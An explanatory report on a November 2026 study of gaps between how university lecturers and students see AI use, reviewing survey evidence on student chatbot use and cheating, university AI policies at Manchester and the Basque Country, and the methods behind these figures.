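# How university students and lecturers see AI use: the November 2026 study and the evidence around it

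## What does a reader need to know about AI and university assessment?

On 11 November 2026, TechRadar's *We need to move beyond a climate of suspicion* reported on a new study that found major gaps between how university students and lecturers see AI. Five days earlier, pressetext's *Studenten nutzen KI nur selten zum Betrügen* ("Students rarely use AI to cheat") described research from the University of Manchester and the University of the Basque Country, which found that many lecturers believe their students use chatbots far more intensively than they really do.

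Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that produces text, code or images on request. It has troubled universities since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because most of what students hand in is text or code. The main concern is assessed work, such as essays, projects and exams, which counts towards a student's mark. Universities often call this work "summative" and call exercises that earn comments but no mark "formative".

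### What a mark proves

A lecturer, which here means anyone who teaches and marks at a university, normally sets the task, tells students the criteria and marks the result. The marks count towards a degree, which employers treat as evidence of what the graduate can do. An older version of the University of Manchester's *Academic Malpractice Procedure* states the premise behind this, that all work and grades should result from the student's own understanding and effort. Supervision ensures this in an invigilated exam, but when students write an essay at home, the marker has always had to infer it from the quality of the text. That inference was reasonable because few people could write a good essay on a subject they did not understand, and paying someone else to write it cost money and risked exposure.

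By late 2026, a chatbot can write a good university essay within minutes. The student supplies the question, the reading list and the marking criteria, and gets back an essay of the right length with a thesis, objections, replies and references. The student can also ask for it in the style of their own earlier work. Chatbots also solve most undergraduate problem sets in mathematics, physics or programming and show the steps. A take-home exam, which students answer at their own desks over some hours or days, adds only a deadline, which constrains the student much more than the chatbot. It is harder to have a chatbot write a report on what happened in a particular laboratory session, though a student can still paste in rough notes and get prose back.

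The University of Manchester's *Types of potential misbehaviour*, a web page for staff, lists the most common signs of AI use in cases the university identified between 2023 and 2025. They were prompts that students had left in the text and references to works that do not exist. A student who reads and checks the output before submitting it can remove both.

Chatbots can make a good essay weaker evidence that the student understands the topic. In an invented example, nine in ten students who understand a topic would hand in a good essay on it, but only one in ten of those who don't understand it would. Understanding then makes a good essay nine times as likely, so the essay is strong evidence of understanding. If chatbots raise the second figure to six in ten, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the marker can conclude very little from the same essay. Honest students' essays become weaker evidence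 too, because the marker can't tell which essays are theirs. The actual rise in the second figure depends on how many students use AI to write about topics they don't understand.

*Trained to stop learning* (2026), a report from the British higher education policy site Wonkhe, says the gap between submitting work and understanding it existed before AI, and blames the design of assessments for widening it. One response is secure assessment, meaning work done under supervision that prevents unauthorised AI use, such as an invigilated or oral exam. The Universidad Politécnica de Cartagena, in south-eastern Spain, advises lecturers to test students on the fundamentals of a subject without access to AI, but welcomes AI as a tutor or practice partner beforehand.

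### Who decides whether students may use AI

Universities still set a great deal of unsupervised work, so they need rules on AI use, and the early ones were patchy. For *The New Calculator?*, Simkute, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 students and 11 educators at two British universities, starting in December 2023. They found unclear guidelines, inconsistent messages from lecturers and a fixation on plagiarism. Students had developed their own unspoken rules about what was appropriate. The sample was small and the period early, but the complaint has lasted. In *Building a working consensus on AI in teaching and learning*, Mark Carrigan (2026), a senior lecturer in education at Manchester, wrote that students there were still hearing "a cacophony of messages", from condemnations of AI to warnings that anyone who did not learn it would fall behind. He attributed this to a real division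 among colleagues. Some want to keep AI out of the university altogether, others share that wish but see no realistic way of doing it, and others think students must prepare for a future full of AI.

The University of Manchester's AI policy, announced to staff in *AI in Teaching and Learning Policy approved* (2026), took effect on 1 September 2026. It requires every summative assessment to carry one of four labels. "AI Prohibited" bars AI completely. "AI Minimal" allows help with presentation, such as copy editing. "AI Permitted" allows more substantial uses, which the lecturer has to specify. "AI-Integrated" makes AI a required part of the task, and the university expects very few assessments to carry this label.

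The university writes the categories, and the lecturer who leads the course unit picks one. Schools, faculties and degree programmes can add guidance for their own context, according to the University of Manchester's *AI in teaching and learning* (2026). Lecturers who want to be more exact can use the university's optional online tool, *Applying AI policy*. They select the AI uses that matter for one assessment and mark each as prohibited, allowed for surface support, allowed for substantial support, or compulsory. Ideally they list no more than 12 to 15 uses, because students are unlikely to read further.

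The four labels differ from the "traffic light" systems common elsewhere, in which red means no AI, amber means it depends and green encourages it. Carrigan objects that lecturers put most assignments in amber because it seems safe, which leaves students without the details they need. The University of Leeds' *Assistance with coursework for taught students* says that Leeds, too, replaced its traffic lights in July 2026. A student who changes university, or even module, may therefore face different rules for the same behaviour.

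A label also only sets a rule, and a student at home can still open a chatbot when an assessment is marked "Prohibited". Canterbury Christ Church University's *Artificial Intelligence Assessment Scale (AIAS)*, which likewise leaves the decision to the module leader, comes with a warning that it "is not an assessment security tool".

The University of the Basque Country (EHU), in northern Spain, puts more weight on the declaration, a student's statement of whether and how they used AI. Its vice-rectorate for academic affairs issued *Principles and Recommendations for Using Generative AI at the EHU* (2025) for the whole institution. The university's *Guide to the Use of Generative AI in Academic Work* says students must explicitly declare any use of generative AI in dissertations, theses and all other assessed work, and cite it where appropriate. The University of Manchester also asks for declarations,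 but its *Guidelines* on AI accept AI correction of spelling and grammar, as long as it does not substantively change the content or meaning.

### What happens when a marker suspects misconduct

Academic misconduct means breaking a university's rules on assessed work, including by using AI where the rules forbid it or not declaring its use. The two universities classify the offence differently. Manchester treats the misuse of generative AI as a form of plagiarism. Its older procedure defined plagiarism as presenting other people's ideas, work or words without acknowledgement, and the current definition also covers material from "digital systems". Manchester tells its staff that plagiarism may not be a perfect fit, but justifies the classification by comparing AI misuse to a student copying and pasting from an article.

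The University of the Basque Country's *Academic honesty in the use of AI* rejects that analogy. It defines plagiarism as copying without citation, and says generative AI produces new content from learned patterns rather than copying specific works. It concludes that using AI is not plagiarism, but that concealing the use or delegating authorship to the software may be academic fraud. The labels matter less in practice, because a student who hides substantial AI use is in trouble at either university. But the Basque wording seems more accurate, because it locates the wrong in the deception and the missing intellectual work. Its ban on delegating authorship could in principle also apply to a student who openly declared that a chatbot wrote everything.

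At Manchester, a case starts when a marker notices something odd. The marker can use a checklist of indicators and may informally ask the student for an explanation. If suspicion remains, the marker needs reasons, evidence and the agreement of an authorised officer before the case can go to a disciplinary panel. Under the older version of the procedure, examiners had to carry on marking the work, where possible, as if they had no suspicions, and withhold the mark from the student until the matter was settled.

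Staff in doubt can also hold a viva, an oral examination in which two academics ask the student how they produced the work and test their knowledge of the subject. The University of Manchester's older procedure provided for vivas where staff suspected that a third party had written the work. Students had at least five working days' notice, and the questioning normally lasted no more than 30 minutes. A viva is probably the best way for a marker to find out whether a student understands what they handed in. But according to the staff page, generative AI is now so prevalent that vivas may in most cases take too many resources to arrange.

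The panel decides on the balance of probabilities, which means whether misconduct is more likely than not. Civil courts use the same standard. It is well below the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt", so a panel can find against a student while still having real doubts. Most penalties change the student's results. A panel in the student's own school handles less serious cases, such as a first offence in a minor piece of work early in a degree, and more serious ones go to the faculty or the university.

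Manchester has two incompatible rules on AI detectors, which are programs that estimate how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Its misconduct page allows a detector's result to support other evidence, but not to be the only evidence in a case. Its AI guidelines, last edited in April 2026, say that detector results cannot currently be used as evidence of malpractice.

In both countries, universities try to separate the person who suspects misconduct from the body that punishes it. At Manchester, a viva cannot itself lead to a penalty. Under guidance from an engineering school at the Universitat Politècnica de València, which is undated and may no longer be current, schools and their lecturers can prevent, detect and report fraud but cannot impose sanctions. This separation protects students but makes more work for lecturers. At Manchester, a lecturer who strongly suspects misconduct but has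 weak evidence must look for more, by questioning the student or asking for a viva, before the case can go to a panel.

### Three disagreements about one essay

Suppose a history student writes a 2,000-word draft, pastes it into a chatbot and asks it to reorder the argument. The chatbot moves her best objection from the end to the beginning, merges two sections and adds some linking sentences. She accepts most of the changes and submits the essay.

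Her lecturer's belief about how many students do what she did can be right or wrong, whatever anyone thinks of the practice. The number is hard to establish because most of the evidence is self-reported, meaning that students describe their own behaviour in surveys with no outside check. The wording of the questions also matters. A survey that asks only whether students have used AI for assessed work counts her the same as a classmate whose chatbot wrote the entire essay.

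Whether she was allowed to do it depends on the module's rules. If the assessment was "AI Prohibited", she broke them. Carrigan (2026), in *Preparing for the new AI in Teaching and Learning Policy*, suggests distinguishing "Minimal" from "Permitted" by asking whether AI changes what the student is saying or only how she says it. Her case is hard to place because every claim in the essay is still hers, but the order of the claims is a good part of the argument in a history essay. Carrigan wants the argument to remain the student's own under "Minimal", so reordering seems to belong under "Permitted", where it is acceptable only if the lecturer's list includes it. In the Basque Country she would have to declare it, and a lecturer might still ask how much of the authorship she had given up.

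Whether it did her any good depends on what an essay is for, which is a question of value. If the purpose is to learn to build an argument, she has skipped the hardest part, but if it is to learn some history and explain it clearly, she may have gained from seeing her material in a better order, as she would from a good tutor's comments. Evidence about what students retain and can later do unaided would help, but it cannot settle on its own which skills a history degree ought to protect. Universities see both benefits and risks. The University of the Basque Country expects that generative AI could significantly benefit students' critical thinking but could also diminish it. Manchester's guidelines list suggestions for strengthening an argument among the potential uses of AI, and the failure to acquire crucial skills among its risks. The balance may shift again if the student is writing in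 her second language. Çelik (2026), in *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, objects that the choice between "permitted" and "cheating" leaves out what such writers learn.

People easily confuse one of these disagreements with another. Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* describes research by Jiahui Luo and Phillip Dawson in which lecturers favoured work done without AI. One suggested that a student who could reach the same quality unaided was more capable and so deserved a higher grade. The lecturers changed their minds about the marks when they learned that the assessment guidelines allowed AI as long as students declared it. They had been treating the value they placed on independent work as a rule. Their worry about independence was still reasonable, and the guidelines did not address it. A survey would not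 settle it either, because a lecturer could accept that fewer students use AI than she had supposed and still think that the history student should have reordered the essay herself.

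## What did the November 2026 study find?

TechRadar and pressetext probably reported on the same study, since their articles appeared five days apart and both concern a gap between lecturers and students over AI. But TechRadar's headline doesn't name a university, so the match is uncertain. The finding about lecturers' beliefs comes from pressetext, while the call to "move beyond a climate of suspicion" comes from TechRadar. If the articles describe different studies, the call may not be based on that finding.

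Two other pieces of research are easy to confuse with this study. *Still emerging* (Song, 2026), a survey by a Manchester researcher, asked staff and students how they saw their own responses to large language models. The Office for Students, which regulates English higher education, and Advance HE published separate research on the day of TechRadar's article.

### Heavy use and cheating

The pressetext article's headline, that students rarely use AI to cheat, is a different and stronger claim than the finding in its opening summary, which concerns only how intensively they use it. A student who uses a chatbot as a tutor every evening may break no rule, while one who uses it only once, to write an essay for an "AI Prohibited" assessment, has cheated. Lecturers could therefore overestimate how intensively students use AI and still underestimate how many cheat. Supporting the headline would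 require a separate measure of rule-breaking.

According to the subheading, lecturers' suspicions are also often exaggerated. That may be true, but the size of the exaggeration matters a great deal, and the opening summary gives no figure for it. A lecturer who thinks nine in ten students use a chatbot every week is wrong whether the true number is eight or three, but she would have much to rethink only if it were three. "Many lecturers" could also overestimate even if the average guess were right, for example if half guessed far too high and half far too low.

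### What the comparison depends on

The two headlines and pressetext's summary don't include the sample sizes, survey questions or figures needed to judge the result properly. The most important detail is how the researchers measured what students "really" do. Studies of this kind usually rely on self-report. If this one did, the result is a perception gap between what lecturers believe and what students report, and either side could be wrong.

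Students have a reason to underreport uses that might count as misconduct, even in an anonymous survey. If 60% of students had a chatbot draft some of their assessed work and a third of those didn't admit it, the survey would record 40%. Lecturers who correctly guessed 60% would then seem to overestimate by 20 percentage points.

The results also depend on who answers the survey. Lecturers who worry about cheating may be more willing to take part than their colleagues, which would push the lecturers' estimates up. Students who enjoy using AI may also be more willing to take part, which would raise reported use and make the gap look smaller. The two groups also need to come from similar courses. If most of the lecturers taught programming and most of the students studied history, the difference in subjects would account for part of the gap.

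Results from two universities cannot represent Britain or Spain, or universities in general. They could still show whether the gap appears at both Manchester and the Basque Country, which are in different countries and have different rules. The survey dates would also matter, because answers from before September 2026 would predate Manchester's four labels.

### Does the finding support less suspicion?

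The finding only partly supports the recommendation to move beyond suspicion. If lecturers do overestimate misuse, they have less reason to distrust a typical student. But a lecturer who believes that chatbots wrote 60 of the 200 essays she has to mark, and then learns that the real number is 20, still doesn't know which 20 they wrote.

The finding also matters more or less to the call depending on what would replace the suspicion. Asking lecturers to trust students more would need good evidence that misuse is rarer than lecturers think. But it could make sense to propose more secure assessment, which would give lecturers less to be suspicious about, even if their estimates were correct.

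## How much do students use AI, and how often against the rules?

Whether lecturers overestimate students' AI use depends on how many students actually use it, and estimates from British surveys range from about two-thirds to nearly all. The highest comes from *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), a report for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. The polling company Savanta surveyed 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for the report in December 2025. Weighting by gender, year of study and type of university brought the sample closer to the student population. The survey found that 95% of students had used AI in at least one way that academic year, and 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work.

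Reported AI use was much lower in a much larger survey. Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University polled more than 6,000 students at seven universities in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland, and 32% said they did not use AI for their studies, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). Two of the researchers, Gow and Illingworth, had previewed the same project in *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…* (2026). They called it their 2025 survey and reported over 7,000 responses, with 30% non-users.

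Other polls are closer to Napier's figure. YouGov asked more than 1,000 British undergraduates, excluding international students, whether they ever used AI for work and study towards their degree, and 66% did. Bristow, in *How can evolving student attitudes inform institutional Gen-AI initiatives?*, gives 64% from another YouGov poll, of over 2,200 students, which the study-support company Studiosity commissioned. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, reports a figure between these results and the higher ones above. He surveyed 1,484 undergraduates in August 2024, and 81% had used at least one chatbot from a list he showed them in the past 12 months.

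### Why the surveys disagree

Part of the difference comes from how the questions were worded. HEPI asked about AI "used for any purpose", including jobs and hobbies, and the options included Grammarly, Google Translate and automatic captions on YouTube. A student who watched a captioned video but never opened a chatbot could count towards the 95%. Only 56% ticked generating text with tools such as ChatGPT, down from 64% a year earlier.

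That doesn't explain the 94%, because HEPI defined generative AI more narrowly before asking about assessed work. It then gave students a list of activities and asked which they had "ever done" when preparing such work, so a single attempt two years ago counts. A list also prompts people to count things they would not have thought of as using AI, such as searching the internet with it (36%). The most common answer was having an AI assistant explain a concept (61%). Napier's 32% are students who say they don't use AI for their studies, which sounds more like a question about habits. A student who tried ChatGPT twice in her first year and then gave it up could truthfully answer as a user in HEPI's survey and a non-user in Napier's.

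Some students may also use AI without noticing, since search engines and writing tools now include it. In a presentation on Scottish survey research, McIlwhan, Drumm and Preston (2026) report that a substantial proportion of students say they do not "knowingly" use generative AI in their studies.

But wording can't be the whole explanation, because YouGov also asked about "ever" using AI and got 66%. YouGov excluded international students, which lowered its figure a little. Napier's researchers found that non-native English speakers were especially heavy users, with 32% using AI daily and another 34% weekly. However, international students made up only about 18% of undergraduates in the official statistics that Newton used, so even if all of them used AI, including them would raise YouGov's figure only to about 72%.

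The choice of respondents probably matters too. The share of students using AI in at least one way rose from 66% in HEPI's 2024 survey to 92% in 2025, but HEPI also changed pollster between the two, from the university admissions service UCAS to Savanta. Students certainly took up AI quickly in that period, but some of the rise may come from the change of respondents. With the same pollster a year later, the figure rose by only three points. If Savanta's respondents are more at ease with technology than other students, weighting by gender and year of study won't correct for that. Napier's sample could have the opposite bias, because students who object to AI on principle have a reason to answer a survey about it.

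American surveys disagree even more about frequency. Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher surveyed students at an unnamed university in spring 2026, and 84% reported using generative AI at least once a week, according to the blogger levon003 in *Research paper* (2026). In St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026), only 13% of students had used a generative AI tool "often" or "very often" that school year, and 28% never had. The wording may explain some of the gap, since a student who uses AI once a week might well answer "sometimes". Use also varied by subject at St. Olaf, where 48% of humanities students had never used a generative AI tool, compared with 21% in natural sciences and mathematics.

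The evidence suggests that a clear majority of students use AI for their studies, many of them lightly. Even in HEPI's sample, 13% said they mostly used traditional sources and rarely used generative AI, and only 18% used AI daily to find or understand such sources. Lecturers may therefore be right that nearly every student has tried AI, but they are probably wrong if they think nearly every student relies on it.

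### How many students break the rules?

Much of this use is legitimate, and some courses require it. Surveys of misuse differ in how they separate legitimate use from misuse. The largest, published in *Science* in May 2026 by Igor Chirikov, René Kizilcec and colleagues, covers more than 95,000 students at 20 American public research universities. Chirikov told the Berkeley writer Maya L. Kapoor that the answers dated from spring 2024, when about two-thirds of the students used generative AI. The table gives the main results for AI users and for all students. I calculated the figures marked "about" from the others.

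| Survey | What it counted | AI users | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEPI (Stephenson and Armstrong) | Ever put AI text directly into assessed work | about 13% | 12% |
| YouGov | Submitted graded work made entirely by AI, unedited | 5% | 3% |
| YouGov | Used AI to create all or part of a graded piece | 23% | 15% |
| Napier (Times Higher Education) | Use AI "most of the time" or "always" when not permitted | 5.2% | about 3.5% |
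| Chirikov and colleagues (Kapoor) | Used AI to cheat | at least 9% | about 6% |
| Newton, direct question | Used AI to cheat in the past 12 months | 11% | 8.9% |
| Newton, indirect estimate | Used AI to cheat in the past 12 months | 26.4% | 21.9% |

HEPI and YouGov counted what students did, whether or not it broke a rule. HEPI's figure for students using AI text includes those whose lecturers allowed it if they declared it. That figure rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in the latest survey. Editing AI-generated text before putting it into assessed work, which 25% had done, is harder to classify. YouGov also asked students what they considered acceptable. Among those who had used AI to create graded work, between 41% and 58%, depending on the method, had done something they themselves called unacceptable.

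Napier's question comes closest to measuring academic misconduct, because it concerned AI use that students knew was forbidden. Among those who used AI for their degree, 67% said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if told not to. The published figures for the rest don't match. In the July report, 5.2% of users break such bans most or all of the time. In April, Gow and Illingworth gave a figure of more than 10% of students for "all or most assessments", and a further 20% for sometimes. The two versions may use different groups of respondents or different answer categories, but in both, roughly 30% might break an explicit ban at least sometimes.

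The researchers reasonably conclude that most students are honest most of the time, but that description also fits a student who uses a chatbot against the rules for one essay in five. A lecturer who needs to trust a particular mark has to consider the 20% who "sometimes" ignore a ban as well as the habitual offenders.

The American figure of "one in ten" is a share of students who used AI, so it needs a similar adjustment, to about 6% of all those surveyed. It is also old, and Chirikov said the survey feels like it is "from a past life already". Chirikov called the numbers conservative because they include only students who recognised that their use was not allowed.

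### Why students under-report, and what indirect questions can do

Newton's two estimates differ so much because he asked about cheating in two ways. When asked directly, 8.9% of students said yes, and another 9.4% had used AI but didn't know whether it was cheating. The better-known 22% is a statistical estimate. The summary of Times Higher Education's *Universities need to ‘redefine cheating’ in age of AI* (2025) wrongly describes it as the share of students who "admitted" using AI to cheat.

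Students have good reason to conceal cheating, because admitting it can lead to punishment and damage their reputation and self-esteem, according to Nguyen and Goto (2024) in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*. At the Vietnamese university they studied, a repeat offence could lead to expulsion. Promising anonymity may not help much if students don't believe the promise, and it doesn't help with those who would rather not admit cheating to themselves. Australian research on ghost-written assignments suggests that concealment can greatly reduce the number of students who admit cheating. When researchers gave students an incentive to tell the truth, two and a half times as many admitted to buying and submitting such work, according to The Cheat Sheet's *Research*, a newsletter issue on academic misconduct.

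Newton's indirect method, a list experiment, estimates how many students cheated without revealing which ones. He gave one group six harmless statements, such as whether they wore glasses for reading, and asked only how many were true. A second group saw the same six plus a seventh, that they had used AI tools to cheat on a university assessment in the last 12 months. Suppose the first group averages 2.50 true statements and the second 2.72. If students were assigned to the groups at random, the six shared statements should add about the same amount to both averages, so the extra 0.22 comes from the seventh. That would mean about 22% of the second group had cheated. Answering "7" would reveal that a student had cheated, so Newton combined the answers "0" and "7" into one option.

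The method only works if students count honestly and if the sensitive statement doesn't change how they answer the others. It is also imprecise because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. With about 600 students in each group, the standard error was 6.5 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 35%. The bottom of that range is almost the same as the 8.9% found by asking directly. Newton's respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and only 24% were aged 20 or under, against 52% of the student population he compared them with. Adjusting for age raised the direct figure only slightly, to 9.2%.

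The Vietnamese study gives the 22% some support. In May 2023, Nguyen and Goto surveyed 1,386 undergraduates and found that 9.6% admitted to cheating with ChatGPT when asked directly, while the list experiment gave 23.7%. The students' own schools sent the invitations, which probably made them less frank. Oddly, the two methods gave almost the same result for students who intended to cheat in future, 22.5% directly and 21.6% indirectly. Perhaps students saw less risk in admitting to a plan than to an offence.

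Chirikov and colleagues also questioned students indirectly, but their estimate for AI users is only about a third of Newton's. Their very large sample came from research universities in another country, and their figure of 9% is a minimum. Given both results, it would be unwise to treat 22% as the established rate for students in general.

Indirect questions can't correct for students who don't think they have cheated. Newton let his respondents decide what "cheating" meant, then asked those who had answered the direct question to describe what they had done. One dyslexic student had AI turn research notes into a first draft, rewrote it, and called this cheating, but another student who had ChatGPT write an essay plan did not. Of the 178 comments, 44 were mainly about planning and only 29 about having AI write most of what the student submitted. About 85% of the whole sample said they knew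 their university's rules. *A Systematic AI Adoption Framework for Higher Education* (2026) found much less confidence in a smaller survey, with 43.7% unsure whether their AI use complied with the rules and 19.1% saying they might be breaking them. Students who misunderstand a rule can therefore make the estimates too high or too low.

Under-reporting of cheating also doesn't justify multiplying every survey figure by three. The Cheat Sheet did something like this when it took an average of 39% from surveys of AI use in academic work, applied the Vietnamese ratio and suggested that cheating might be "nearly universal". But the 39% included permitted uses, which students have much less reason to hide.

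### What exam results at Brown University can prove

Students' behaviour can be better evidence than what they say about themselves. TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams* describes a case at Brown University in the United States. After a gunman killed two students there in December 2025, some students felt uncomfortable taking exams in class, so the economics professor Serrano allowed take-home exams in his course on welfare economics. The course usually attracted about 30 students, but this time 86 signed up.

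Serrano's students averaged 96% on the midterm exam, compared with the usual 65% to 80%, although he had made it harder to allow for the unlimited time. He put the exam through ChatGPT and got answers that closely resembled his students' in language and reasoning. After the class learned that the final would be held in an exam room, 18 students left the course and nine more missed the exam. The remaining 59 averaged 48.6%, whereas no earlier class had averaged below 65%.

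These results show that the take-home marks gave almost no evidence of what the students could do unaided. Widespread AI use is by far the most likely explanation for the 96%, given the similar answers and the harder exam. But the difference between the two averages doesn't measure how many students cheated. At home, students could also consult notes, take as long as they liked and perhaps work together, which would all raise marks without AI. The two averages also cover different groups, because 27 students never sat the final.

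Cheating on the midterm doesn't directly reduce anyone's mark on a later exam, so the low final average needs a separate explanation. Students may have studied less because they expected to take the final at home. The promise of take-home exams may also have attracted weaker or less interested students, and some may have done badly because they were still anxious about sitting in an exam room.

The chart is even weaker evidence against any individual student, because an honest student who relies on notes could easily lose 30 points in an exam hall. TechSpot's article therefore goes too far in inferring that only two students probably worked without AI, one who scored 95.5% and then 95%, and another who went from 55% to 59%. Serrano's remedy didn't require him to identify anyone. He discarded the midterm, made the final worth 80% of the grade and lowered the pass mark from 50% to 40%. When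 he went public, a university committee asked for a separate complaint against each student, but the class averages could not support individual complaints.

Even if most of this class cheated, the case is compatible with the survey results. Surveys average over all kinds of courses, while this course had an unsupervised exam that seems to have attracted dozens of extra students. The case suggests that misuse can be very common where the opportunity is good and the risk is low. British students have plenty of opportunity. In Newton's sample, written coursework made up about half of the average student's assessment over the previous year, and unsupervised online exams made up more than a quarter.

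### Does using ChatGPT lead to plagiarism?

Students who use AI more also report more misconduct. In the American survey, 26% of daily users said they had used it to cheat, compared with 7% of monthly users. Chirikov told Kapoor that he didn't know whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more often.

Researchers at the University of the Basque Country, one of the two universities behind the research that pressetext described, found a similar pattern among 507 of its students. How often students used ChatGPT for academic purposes correlated with plagiarism, but the researchers drew the bolder conclusion that causality between the two was "virtually non-existent", according to the university's *A study disproves claim that AI use directly triggers plagiarism* (2025). A lack of motivation and a "culture of cheating", such as having friends who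 plagiarise, had much more to do with plagiarism. The researchers also looked at academic achievement, workload, competitiveness and ignorance of the consequences.

The design, as the university describes it, can't support that conclusion. The researchers compared students who already differed in how much they used ChatGPT, and nothing in the description suggests that they changed anyone's use. Adjusting for other characteristics can show that a correlation is partly due to something else, such as low motivation leading to both heavy ChatGPT use and plagiarism, but it can't rule out a causal effect. If ChatGPT makes coursework so easy that a student loses interest and then starts to plagiarise, the loss of motivation is part of how ChatGPT led to the plagiarism, and adjusting for motivation would hide that part of the harm. The same could happen with the culture of cheating, if friends began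 to cheat because ChatGPT made it easy.

ChatGPT use was still one of three factors, along with motivation and the culture of cheating, that together accounted for almost 30% of dishonest behaviour. That presumably means almost 30% of the differences in dishonesty between students, so most of the differences remain unexplained. The study does give a reason to doubt that ChatGPT is the main cause of plagiarism, but that is a weaker claim than the one in its title.

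The word "plagiarism" is also a problem, because the university's own guidance doesn't count AI use as plagiarism. A student who took the same view could submit an essay written entirely by ChatGPT and truthfully report no plagiarism. A better test would give randomly chosen classes different access to AI and compare what students then did, using evidence other than self-reports.

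## Do lecturers overestimate students' AI use?

Lecturers probably overestimated students' everyday AI use in Britain in late 2024 and in Germany in mid-2025. It is less clear that they still do, because students' use has grown quickly. Surveys can't show whether lecturers overestimate cheating, since students have good reason to hide it.

### Guessing the other group's answers

*Are they just delegating?* (Albers, Strauß and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison. Starting in May 2025, it surveyed lecturers and students at German universities about six tasks that both groups do: looking up information, finding academic literature, writing, coding, translating and making visualisations. The abstract reports 113 lecturers and 123 students, but the methods section reports 123 lecturers and 113 students.

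For each task, participants rated how often they used AI, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). They also moved a slider between "100% me" and "100% AI" to show how much AI contributed to the result, and the researchers call this contribution delegation. A student who consults a chatbot about every essay but writes each one herself, for example, would score high on frequency and low on delegation. Students and lecturers then answered the same questions about each other.

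Participants could earn a bonus for accurate predictions. If a lecturer's average guess about frequency matched the students' average, the researchers gave an extra €5 to a charity of the lecturer's choice. For delegation, they gave €5 if the guess came within 5% of the students' average and €9 if it matched exactly. Students received the money themselves, €1 for a match on frequency and €1 or €9 on delegation. A bonus gives people a reason to state their best guess instead of using the survey to complain about students or lecturers.

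Students reported using AI more often than lecturers did, but only by 0.35 points on the five-point scale. They also delegated more to it, by about 16 points out of 100. However, lecturers used AI for translation more often than students did.

Lecturers and students each overestimated the other's AI use. Across both groups, the average guess was off by 1.02 points on frequency and 25.89 points on delegation. Lecturers' errors were slightly larger than students', at roughly 1.07 points against 0.97 on frequency and 27 against 25 on delegation. The researchers had expected lecturers to judge better because they observe so many students, but found no sign of this.

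The paper describes the 1.02 and 25.89 points as the amounts by which people overestimated, which is misleading. They are average misses, which count guesses that are too low the same as guesses that are too high. If students' true average were 3, and half the lecturers guessed 2 and half guessed 4, the average miss would be a full point even though their average guess was exactly right. The misses on frequency are also inflated because participants could choose only whole numbers. If students averaged 2.5 on a task, even the best guess would be half a point off.

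The overestimates must therefore be smaller than these figures, perhaps much smaller. Students assumed that lecturers used AI about as much as they did. Students' own ratings were only 0.35 points above lecturers', so students probably overestimated lecturers' use by around a third of a point on average. Lecturers predicted very frequent use and high delegation by students, so overestimation probably explains more of lecturers' error than of students'.

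Albers and colleagues connect the lecturers' high guesses to a broader suspicion of students in higher education. But students' guesses about lecturers were about as inaccurate, and students have no comparable reason to suspect lecturers. The six tasks also include many legitimate uses of AI, so a lecturer who guesses that students often use it to translate isn't accusing them of anything.

Neither sample was representative. Of the 1,091 lecturers who began the survey, only about one in nine were included in the analysis, and those who finished may have had unusually strong views on AI. The researchers tried to recruit students through universities but got only 47, so they turned to Prolific, the paid research website that Newton also used. If students on Prolific use AI more than others do, lecturers overestimated typical students' use by even more than the study suggests.

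### What the gap is made of

The perception gap in such a study has two parts:

lecturers' estimate − self-report = (lecturers' estimate − actual use) + (actual use − self-report)

The first bracket is the lecturers' error, and the second is the students' under-reporting. A survey can measure their sum but not the size of each.

In an invented example, lecturers guess on average that 50% of students had a chatbot write part of an essay this term, and 30% of students say they did. If the true figure is 32%, the lecturers' error accounts for 18 points of the 20-point gap, but if it is 48%, their error accounts for only 2 points and students' under-reporting for the other 18. The true figure could even be 55%, in which case lecturers would have underestimated the practice, although the survey would make them appear to have overestimated it by 20 points.

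Few students have a reason to hide that they looked something up with AI, so under-reporting probably explains little of the German result for that task. It can explain much more when the question is about cheating. In Vietnam, Nguyen and Goto got a figure more than twice as high when they asked indirectly as when they asked directly. A lecturer who guessed the higher figure would have seemed to overestimate cheating while being about right.

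The German bonuses could in principle have removed this problem, because they rewarded lecturers for predicting what students would report. A lecturer who thought that students delegated half their writing to AI but would admit to only a third had to guess a third to win the bonus. But many lecturers may still have estimated what students actually delegated, because that was how the question was worded and the bonuses were small.

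### Coursera's disappearing gap

In October 2024, the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 1,000 students and 501 lecturers at UK universities for Coursera, a company that sells online courses. Lecturers thought that students used AI to complete 43% of their studies, while students put the figure at 24% (FE News, *Students are using AI significantly less in their studies than educators think*). A year later, the students' figure had doubled to 48%, 2 points above the lecturers' estimate of 46% (FE News, *Higher education divide widens*, 2025).

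If the figures are taken at face value, lecturers overestimated students' AI use in 2024 but were right in 2025, mainly because students' use had risen. The students' figure rose by 24 points, while the lecturers' estimate rose by only three. A claim that lecturers overestimate AI use therefore needs to specify the year. The 2024 result is now out of date, and the German survey is also more than a year old.

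The doubling is hard to reconcile with Coursera's other results. The share of students using AI for exam revision rose from 43% to 44%, and the share using it to write content such as essays rose from 39% to 45%. The share using it for research fell from 56% to 42%. Perhaps the same students were using AI much more heavily, but a different sample could also explain some of the change. Students may also have become more candid. In 2024, 43% of them thought that using AI to help with university work should count as cheating, which would have given them a reason to play down their own use.

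Students and lecturers may also have been asked different questions. Coursera's 2025 announcement says that students used AI to "complete" 48% of their studies, but that lecturers estimated that 46% of those studies "involve" AI. A student who has a chatbot explain a theorem and then solves the problem herself has involved AI but hasn't used it to complete the task. If students answered about completion and lecturers about involvement, the two percentages aren't directly comparable, and the lecturers' estimate was too low, since any work completed with AI also involves it. Coursera may just have varied the wording, though. The meaning of a percentage of someone's "studies" is also unclear, since students could count hours, assignments or something else.

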